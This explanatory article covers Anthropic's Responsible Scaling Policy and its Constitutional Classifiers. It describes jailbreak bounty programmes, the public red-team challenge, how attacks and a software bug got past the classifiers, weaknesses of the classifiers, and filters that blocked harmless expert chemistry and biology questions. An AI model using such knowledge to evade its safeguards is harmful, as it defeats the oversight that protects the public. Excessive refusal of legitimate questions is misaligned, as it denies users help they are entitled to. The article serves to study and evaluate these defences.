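# AI safety framework requirements that led developers to build new safeguards

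## What is a required safeguard, and what would show that it was not lowered?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names dangerous abilities its models might acquire and sets out the protections a model must have once it acquires them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the idea.

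Anthropic writes its own requirements, judges whether it has met them, and can change them with its board's approval. Critics argue that a developer in this position will lower a requirement it cannot meet. Anthropic replies that its policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards. Its main evidence is the ASL-3 Standard, a set of protections it first applied in May 2025.

### The if-then commitment

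In 2023 nobody could say which dangerous abilities AI models would develop, or when, so Anthropic promised to apply stricter protections if a model reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) uses the term Capability Threshold for a level of dangerous ability that the company specifies in advance. Models that reach it must have Required Safeguards, which are meant to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

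A commitment to a safeguard also needs a consequence for failing to meet it. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling, delay the release of new models, or both, whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply. By version 2.2, the company had added several steps to take before a full stop. It could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or handing a sensitive subject to a weaker model. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model or, where the gap was in security, delete it. It would also not train any equally capable model until the security requirement was met. A developer could therefore miss a required safeguard, keep selling the model and still comply, as long as the interim measures were as good.

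Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was comfortably below it. The company did something close to this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard without having determined that the model needed those protections, partly to gain practice with them before they became necessary. Anthropic (2026) still described biology as a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but these results do not establish that the risk is high.

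Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions on whether a model is far enough below a threshold and whether the safeguards meet the standard. They then share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

### The ladder of safety levels

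Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was the baseline for every Claude model until May 2025. It included training the model to refuse harmful requests, enforcing a usage policy, and guarding against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is also meant to stop capable attackers who do not work for a state.

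Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and planned to define them as it got closer to them. Unlike a biosafety laboratory, which knows which pathogens it has to contain, Anthropic was writing rules for systems that did not exist. In 2023 it compared this to "building the airplane while flying it".

### What ASL-3 demands

A dangerous model can cause harm through the developer's own service or after someone steals the model. The ASL-3 Standard has two parts, one for each of these risks.

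The Deployment Standard deals with misuse of the service. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to answer anyway. Most jailbreaks are of limited use to somebody building a weapon, who needs reliable help through many steps. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous because it works across most questions in a forbidden field. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 deployment measures at universal jailbreaks. It did not try to stop every narrower jailbreak, or to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

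The Security Standard deals with theft of the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines without the official product's filters or monitoring.

Both the Security Standard and the Deployment Standard apply once a model reaches Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The help is judged against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Anthropic acknowledged that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure exactly where to draw the line. It keeps a more specific list of worrying capabilities, which it treats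 as sensitive. A separate threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, required the Security Standard but not the Deployment Standard.

To meet the Deployment Standard in version 2.2, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria:

- map the ways an attacker could misuse the system
- build several layers of defence
- put them through red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards
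- find and fix jailbreaks quickly
- specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was working
- set rules for trusted users who get a less restricted model
- account for versions that run on other companies' platforms

Red-teaming is the most demanding item. It has to show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with the other tools they have. Anthropic set no minimum number of hours and no pass mark, reasoning that the right mark depends on other things, such as how fast it can detect and repair a jailbreak. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves outsiders without a number to check.

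The Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees without access to the systems that handle weights, and state programmes that target many organisations. It did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected the work to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees.

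By 2025, safety frameworks mainly required a result and rarely specified a method, so the company chose how to reach it. This lets engineers replace a weak method with a better one, but a company could also relax a requirement without changing its text, by interpreting "highly unlikely" or "highly protected" more loosely.

### How the policy has changed

Anthropic keeps a dated list of every version on its website.

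| Effective date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | Defines ASL-2 and ASL-3; commits Anthropic to pause or delay if safeguards are not ready |
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Separates capability thresholds from required safeguards; replaces many specific ASL-3 controls with required outcomes |
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds a higher weapons threshold and splits the AI research threshold in two; drops the promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
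| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Narrows the range of insiders that the ASL-3 Security Standard covers |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Rewrites the policy; separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry; ends the pause commitment |
| 2 April to 26 May 2026 | 3.1 to 3.3 | Clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause; gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside review of risk reports; revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
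| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | Revises the threshold for automated AI research; changes who sees unredacted risk reports and which dates the reports cover |

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which it still listed as current on 2 December 2026, Anthropic commits to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. This includes keeping filters at least as robust as the first ones it deployed. The thresholds no longer include radiological and nuclear weapons.

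### The lowering charge and Anthropic's answer

The charge is that developers lower their required safeguards to what they can achieve, when they had promised to pause instead. If this is right, a required safeguard is little more than a forecast of what the developer expects to manage. A pause is expensive, and a developer that can edit its own promise can always avoid one. On this view, the May 2025 amendment was a small case, since Anthropic narrowed the security requirement in the same month that it first applied it, and the end of the pause commitment in 2026 was a large one. People had reason to take the earlier promise at face value, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still presented it as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The 2023 text allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency,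 but from the second version onward a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after the 2026 rewrite and complained that the company had let the pause promise look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund had already thought a real pause unlikely.

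When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it conceded that the requirements at the higher levels were very hard for one company to meet alone. It added that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It was much more confident about ASL-3. Anthropic had hoped from the start that the RSP would act as a "forcing function", a commitment that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone, and it judged that this had happened. It said its staff had developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. These are separate models that screen what users send and what Claude produces. Anthropic also said that the ASL-3 Standard as a whole had proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

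This is a company's account of its own conduct, from a post that defends a looser policy, so it needs support from other sources. Williams and Freund support a narrower claim, that version 3.0 weakened promises about future safeguards but lowered none of those already in place. The charge and the answer may both be correct, because the strongest evidence for each concerns different safety levels. Anthropic specified ASL-3 in detail and then put it into operation, but it never fully defined the levels above.

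### Four tests

A developer can rebut the charge that it lowered a requirement by showing that the requirement stayed as strict as it began and that the developer met it. Anthropic goes further and claims that its policy also led to the safeguards. Four questions cover both claims.

1. Did the requirement come before the safeguard?
2. Did its wording and interpretation stay at least as strict?
3. Did the safeguard meet it, on evidence outsiders can check?
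4. Did the requirement cause the work?

Dates mostly show whether a requirement came before the safeguard. If a developer builds a filter and then writes a rule requiring one, the rule only describes what already exists. Anthropic's 2023 policy meets this test well, because in it Anthropic already called for "classifiers or similar technologies" at ASL-3 and predicted that the level would impose "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. But Anthropic also reported in the policy that it was already running a classifier on prompts and outputs under ASL-2, so the requirement has to predate the stronger system rather than the general idea of a filter.

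Strictness is harder to judge. A developer can loosen a requirement by raising the threshold, weakening the safeguard attached to it, or reading the same words more leniently. Anthropic's change logs show changes in wording but not in interpretation, and version 2.2 left unintended ambiguities to the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive. A company may also have a good reason to relax a requirement, such as learning that a threat matters less than it had thought, so the reason for a change and its timing both matter. Anthropic now makes a similar distinction in version 3.4, where it commits to trying not to make its published safety goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them.

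A developer's own judgment that it complied is weak evidence. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its policy roughly once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards work. Better evidence comes from people who tried to break the safeguards and could report what they found. Such evidence is likely to be more plentiful for the filters, which any user can probe, than for security, where publishing the details could help a thief.

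Judging whether the policy caused these safeguards requires a guess about what Anthropic would have done without it. Model weights are valuable property, and Anthropic was already promising to protect them as such in 2023, so some of the security work would surely have happened anyway. The filters have a weaker commercial case, since they add computing costs and sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic argues for binding itself on the grounds that such safety work needs cooperation from many parts of the company and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities, so it tends to lose out without a commitment. If that is right, there should be evidence that Anthropic moved staff onto the work, that it delayed launches until the work was done, or that rival developers without such a requirement built less.

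## How do the classifiers built to block weapons misuse work?

A classifier guard is a separate model, or a small add-on to the main one, that blocks a defined class of harmful content. It serves as a second check in case a jailbreak gets past Claude's own training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a way to build these guards in January 2025, sixteen months after Anthropic's first policy called for classifiers at ASL-3. Anthropic has based its weapons filters on that method since.

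The researchers wanted a filter that would stop universal jailbreaks without making Claude much slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse. They also expected the threats and the attacks to change, so they wanted to be able to update what the filter blocked without collecting new data by hand.

### Written rules

The method starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English that define which content the classifiers should block and which they should allow. The name comes from Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic technique that trains Claude itself on a list of principles. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post announcing the method, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

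Sharma and colleagues published one full constitution, which covers chemical weapons. Its prohibited list includes any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering a Schedule 1 chemical, the class that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The list also includes ways to get around export controls and suppliers' checks.

The list of permitted content is much longer. It includes harmless chemistry, such as common medicines, cooking and school laboratory work, and topics unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening advice. It also includes requests that are plainly harmful but don't involve chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money or running a phishing scam. Claude's own refusal training and other safeguards are meant to handle those requests, and including them in the list helps the classifier learn the limits of its narrow task.

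Adding training examples drawn from the list of what is permitted made the classifier less likely to block harmless requests and raised its robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. This is probably because the researchers set the classifier's threshold by how many harmless requests it blocks. If a classifier confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry, its developers have to make it more lenient to keep it usable, which lets more attacks through.

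Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists three categories of use for the filters the company deployed in May 2025: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be permissible but are also relevant to the threats the company had in mind. The third category causes most of the difficulty, since a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may need to know some of the same things. At first, the filters covered only biological weapons.

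### From rules to training examples

Training a classifier requires many labelled examples, but few real ones exist of people asking an AI model for help with a chemical weapon. Anthropic therefore generates them with a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which has not been trained to refuse. This model writes questions across every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.

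The researchers then translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the content however it is worded. For some versions of the classifier, they also had a model invent new attacks. They left this step out for the chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too close to the prohibited categories. They also add harmless material collected from contractors, which helps reduce false positives, the harmless requests that a classifier wrongly blocks.

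If Anthropic finds a weakness, it can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues did this several times during development.

### Stopping an answer partway through

The 2025 design had two classifiers, one for what the user sends and one for what Claude writes. Both were versions of Claude that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on this one task.

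The input classifier works much like an ordinary chatbot. A template combines the user's text with a question about whether that text is harmful, and the word the model predicts next determines the verdict.

The output classifier is harder to build because chat products show an answer as the model produces it. Checking only the finished answer would be simpler, but users would have to wait to see any of it. The classifier therefore estimates, after every token (a word or part of a word), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. Once this estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

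In training, the researchers know whether each complete answer is harmful, so they compare that label with the estimate at every position:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over all positions *t* of the error between *y* and *p*ₜ

Here *y* is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens. The error is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure that grows steeply as the estimate nears the wrong value. The next-token term trains the classifier to keep predicting ordinary text well, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets the weight of that term.

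In real use, the system cannot restart an answer after stopping it, so a single high estimate decides the outcome. To bring training closer to this, the researchers also spend the first three quarters of it gradually replacing *p*ₜ with the highest estimate so far. They found that using the highest estimate from the start made training unstable.

An output classifier could still stop an answer too late, after the user has seen the dangerous part. To check this, the researchers took answers to 10,000 jailbreak prompts and cut each one off where the classifier would have stopped it. In 1.17% of the attempts, the part the user would have seen was already harmful, according to another model that compared it with an unrestricted answer.

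### The first human tests

Anthropic tested a prototype by paying people to break it. It received 800 applications through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Each tester tried to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten.

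Sharma and colleagues used usage logs to estimate the testers' total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary comes from the low end of that range. They calibrated the estimate using the testers' self-reported hours, which may have raised it.

The testers submitted 113 reports, and none contained a universal jailbreak. Under the payment rule, a question counted as answered if the reply had at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and nine reports met that standard on more than six of the ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model would give, no report met the standard on more than five questions, though the best tester reached six by combining several reports. Over 30 reports had an answer to the easiest question, but only four had one to the hardest.

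One report did appear to answer everything, but this was due to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. When Anthropic's researchers tested later versions, they again found that bugs in the surrounding software could be as effective as a jailbreak.

These results are less impressive because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks that much should be hard to get past, and Anthropic could never have sold it. The payment rule may also have made the system look stronger than it was, since a tester who had obtained half the detail had no financial reason to look for more.

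Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to show why a leaky filter might still be worth having. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps and every one must succeed. With an unrestricted model, they assume a 95% chance of success at each step. For the guarded model they take their best tester as a guide. That gives a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer, which still leads to success 95% of the time, and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one, which leads to success half the time. The average chance per step is then:

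0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

A 50-step process has about an 8% chance of being finished if each step succeeds 95% of the time, but only about two in a million if each succeeds 77% of the time. In the researchers' simulation, the typical reduction was around 100,000-fold. The model treats each step as independent and doesn't allow for retries, though a real person whose first attempt failed could ask more questions. The researchers offer it as an illustration, and the exact figure deserves little weight. The more solid finding is that slightly lower reliability at each step can greatly reduce the chance of finishing a long process.

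### A version people could use

To cut refusals, the researchers wrote a much longer list of permitted content, trained on more data and reset the thresholds. They also built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to cut costs, because it is a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they had used for the prototype.

The paper's best-known figures come from a version of this improved system that covered only chemical weapons. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted that this increase was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested the system with about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

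It is easy to combine these figures with the human test and conclude that a filter with a 0.38-point cost had survived thousands of hours of attack. The paper actually describes different systems:

| System in the 2025 paper | Weapons covered | Effect on Claude.ai traffic | Test of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Refused about 44% | 183 active human testers |
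| Improved classifiers, same rules | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | False positives of about 1.74% | Sample of prompts from the human test |
| Improved classifiers, chemical rules | Chemical only | Refusals up 0.38 points | Machine-generated jailbreaks |

With the prototype's broader rules, the improved classifiers had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. They also did better than the prototype on a sample of the human testers' prompts, but this is a weak test because those testers were attacking a different system, and people adapt to a filter when they can see how it responds. In February 2025, Anthropic held a public challenge in which real attackers tried to get past a version focused on chemical weapons.

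The same sample of prompts gives a rough idea of how much each layer contributed. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because many had drifted away from the original question. Claude's ordinary refusal training lowered that only to 14%. Adding the prototype's input classifier reduced it to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

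The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this by applying Anthropic's prices to a sample of real traffic, in which users sent about 19,300 tokens on average, including long documents and earlier turns, and Claude wrote about 600. Most of the added cost therefore came from having a second model process everything users sent. That is a large increase for a company to accept permanently on every conversation, when almost none of them involve weapons.

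### Checking the question and answer together

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a replacement that needed less compute and was harder to break. The researchers first attacked the existing design and found that its output classifier checked Claude's answers without the questions. It could therefore miss answers that look innocent alone and are recognisably dangerous only next to the request.

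The researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the user's message, then keeps checking Claude's answer in the context of that message as Claude writes it. The researchers did not need a new training technique because the existing input classifier worked well in the new role.

They compared the two designs in another paid programme with eight questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 queries against the old design and two in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. Four of the 13 answered all eight questions and, by the testers' own account, took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier answered all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

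An attack that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the successful attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it took GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The researchers did not rely on this effect, because the loss varied so much between attacks that someone could probably find one that reduced performance less.

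The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now checked Claude's output as well as the user's input. The next two changes reduced the compute needed.

### Why two stages cost less than one

Nearly all conversations are obviously harmless, so running a large classifier on every one wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues instead used a cascade, in which a smaller classifier checks all the traffic first. It passes anything suspicious to the large classifier, which determines whether to block it.

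To see how much compute a small classifier saves by screening exchanges for a large one, suppose there are 1,000 exchanges of equal length. The large classifier uses 3 units of compute per exchange, and the small one uses 1. The small classifier passes 10% of the exchanges on to the large one. Both the ratio and the percentage are close to those in Anthropic's system.

- Large classifier on everything: 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 units
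- Cascade: 1,000 × 1 for the small classifier, plus 100 × 3 for the large one = 1,300 units

The cascade costs 43% as much as running the large classifier on all traffic. In general, if the small classifier costs a fraction *r* of what the large one costs and passes on a fraction *e* of the traffic, the cascade costs *r* + *e* times as much as the large classifier alone. It saves money when *r* + *e* is below 1.

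In a cascade, the small classifier can wrongly flag more conversations because a flag only leads to a second check by the large classifier, which the user never notices. In a one-stage system, wrongly flagging 10% of conversations would make the product unusable. The large classifier can't catch an attack that the small one misses, so the researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their own test data.

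The complete cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient large classifier gave a threefold reduction without any cascade, so cascading accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 in the example.

Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None of them produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unrestricted model's. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it is an important qualification because a bounty programme shows only what its participants can do for the money on offer.

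### Using the model's own activations

In the worked example, the small classifier that runs first uses 1,000 of the 1,300 units of compute, or 77%. Further savings had to come mainly from reducing the compute used by this first check.

As Claude processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. The system normally uses them to work out the next token and then discards them, but they also contain information about the subject of the text. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Because Claude has already computed the activations, the probe requires almost no extra computation.

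Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A simple probe can react to a single odd token, so the researchers average its scores over 16 tokens in training and use a similar running average in operation. It can also score harmless text as risky, because each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two answers had the same innocent opening and one later became dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the opening.

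To correct this, the researchers give each position a weight that rises exponentially with the probe's score there. Positions with low scores hardly count, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score even when the answer later turns harmful. If the probe gives a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange, that position counts heavily and training corrects the score. This suits a live filter, where one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

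In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the large one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two separate classifiers. The probe and the large classifier tended to make different mistakes, so each caught some of what the other missed.

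In the final system, the probe checks everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. In the worked example, 55 exchanges at 3 units each would use 165 units, compared with 1,300 for the earlier cascade. This roughly eightfold reduction is in line with what the researchers report. However, a probe depends on the activations of one particular model, so Anthropic has to train a new one for each new Claude.

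### How the four systems compare

Cunningham and colleagues compared all four designs on cost, robustness and refusals. The costs below are relative to the older pair of classifiers, and the last column shows the share of real traffic each system refused.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
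| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The large fall in compute use is easy to believe because it follows from how the system works. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of about 1% of the compute for Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. Those percentages refer to different Claude models, so the table is a better guide to the saving.

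The improvement in robustness is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. But if the final system had been as weak as the oldest one, they would have found only three or four vulnerabilities in that many queries, so finding only one could easily be luck. The evidence is better for the newer designs as a group, in which testers found eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. This comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic changed half of the questions and raised the top reward to $35,000 partway through the series.

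Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38-point rise in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that the same researchers measured for their own later version of the older design. The final system refused more often than the two designs just before it. This may be partly because the probe tends to flag harmless science, though the researchers took the measurements at different times. The final system refused about one exchange in 2,000, which most users would never notice.

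### Missed attacks, false positives and cost

Every classifier produces a score, and its developers choose the threshold at which it blocks. If they lower the threshold, they catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests. Anthropic usually fixes the false-positive rate first, then looks for the classifier that catches the most attacks within that limit. For most of the 2026 experiments, it allowed refusals on 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

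Most of the exchanges that even a very accurate filter blocks will be harmless, because so few users are trying to build a weapon. If one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt, a filter that blocks 0.05% of traffic will block 50 of those 100,000 exchanges, and at least 49 of the 50 will be harmless.

The average also doesn't show which users are affected. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on sets of harmless exam questions. The classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is written for specialists. They also blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, on top of the 3.6% that Claude already refused. People who know the most chemistry are the most likely to be blocked, and they include many who could make the best use of the model.

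A developer can reduce both kinds of error by spending more on larger classifiers. Larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate, and they generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness. The cascade and the probe matter for safety as well as cost because a company that needs to run its best classifier on only a twentieth of its traffic can afford a better one.

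Even with cheaper classifiers, Anthropic still had to block harmless requests in order to catch dangerous ones when it released a much more capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that caught almost all biology questions. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It therefore set the filters to catch a wide safety margin of requests that were very probably harmless, and accepted that this would frustrate people with ordinary questions about their health or coursework.

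To reduce the effect of false positives, Anthropic sends biology requests that a classifier flags in Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model that can still answer, instead of blocking them. A user whose request is flagged by mistake then gets a somewhat weaker answer rather than none. As of Fable 5.2, Anthropic still runs these checks on every request and handles most flagged requests in a similar way, but it blocks some outright.

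In August 2026, Anthropic announced an updated filter. Over the previous several weeks, it had rewritten the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the update reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic reported that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it gave no figure for missed attacks, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the drop came from greater accuracy or partly from greater leniency.

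Fable 5 continued to hand over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left it unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Better rules can't fully solve this problem, because a legitimate researcher and an attacker may send the same request. Anthropic plans to check who these users are and give approved researchers a less restricted model.

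## Did the classifiers meet the deployment standard?

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard required safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's ability to help with weapons. The case is fairly strong for the public product if one accepts Anthropic's reading of that phrase, but the evidence is mixed on a stricter reading. For eleven months, Anthropic also failed to run the classifiers for one large group of users, the contractors who rate and test its models.

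### What counts as robust

Anthropic's target did not originally include a number, and in May 2025 the company still did not offer one. Nobody has good statistics on how often AI helps people build weapons, so nobody can calculate how much a safeguard lowers the risk. Anthropic instead set out to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use such a weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" in the way.

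Anthropic had in mind a non-expert attacker who would have to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers detailed and correct. When Anthropic first made its commitment, such jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them. It described the standard as a promise to change that.

Anthropic rejected two stricter readings of the standard. One would have required it to guard against every path to harm, including unlikely ones that are much harder to block, and the other would have required safeguards that never failed on the paths it had chosen to guard against. Anthropic pointed out that its policy also calls for monitoring and for fixing jailbreaks quickly, which would make little sense if meeting the standard meant that no jailbreak could ever work. The policy also describes good risk management as "proportional"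 and "iterative". Anthropic thought that the drawbacks of extreme restrictions would outweigh their benefits and that such restrictions could get in the way of its other safety work.

This is a convincing argument against requiring perfection, but a standard can require more than a significant obstacle without requiring perfection. One of the standard's criteria asked for red-teaming to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. A significant obstacle can still leave a determined person with a decent chance. Anthropic also published its interpretation in the same document as its finding of compliance, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose that interpretation before it saw the results.

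### Seven criteria, unevenly documented

Anthropic answered the standard's seven criteria one by one. Outsiders can check some of the answers much better than others.

| Criterion | What Anthropic offered in May 2025 | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Advice from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and other experts | A short summary |
| Layers of defence | Refusal training, live classifiers, later review of traffic, a bounty programme, searches for jailbreaks on forums and black markets | A general description |
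| Red-teaming | A public challenge, a bounty programme and automated tests | Detailed results for older classifiers, summary figures for the new ones |
| Rapid repair | Retraining on variations of known attacks | The results of one experiment |
| Monitoring | A list of warning signs, with corrective action within 30 days of a serious one | The list, almost without numbers |
| Trusted users | Manual vetting of organisations that need an unfiltered model | General conditions |
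| Other companies' platforms | Internal documentation | A brief statement that the same protections apply |

The entry on monitoring is the most disappointing. Anthropic was supposed to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was working well enough. It listed what it would watch for, such as leaked login credentials or jailbreaks for sale, but rarely said what level would be unacceptable.

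### The public challenge

The best evidence on human attackers comes from the public challenge of early 2025. Anthropic gave participants eight questions about chemical weapons and graded their answers against a list of details that an unrestricted model tends to include. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

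Progress on one question did not carry over easily to the next. People who had answered seven questions still needed at least three hours of active work for the last one, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. In 2026, Anthropic counted only one universal jailbreak against its first generation of classifiers, so most of the four people who answered all eight questions had probably combined several methods.

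Participants got feedback from a grader after every attempt, which showed whether they were getting closer. A real attacker would have no grader, and a novice with a home-made jailbreak would have to guess whether the answer was right, so in this respect the 50-hour figure understates the difficulty. But once a jailbreak is published, others can copy it without repeating the work of finding it, so the figure overstates the difficulty for them.

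Anthropic also used the grades to argue that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Across the eight questions, successful jailbreaks earned an average total of 38.7 points, compared with about 56 for an unrestricted model. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing mark for a question. The eight passing marks add up to 35, so participants had little reason to score much higher. On one question, the jailbreaks scored higher than the unrestricted model, by 4.8 points to 4.4.

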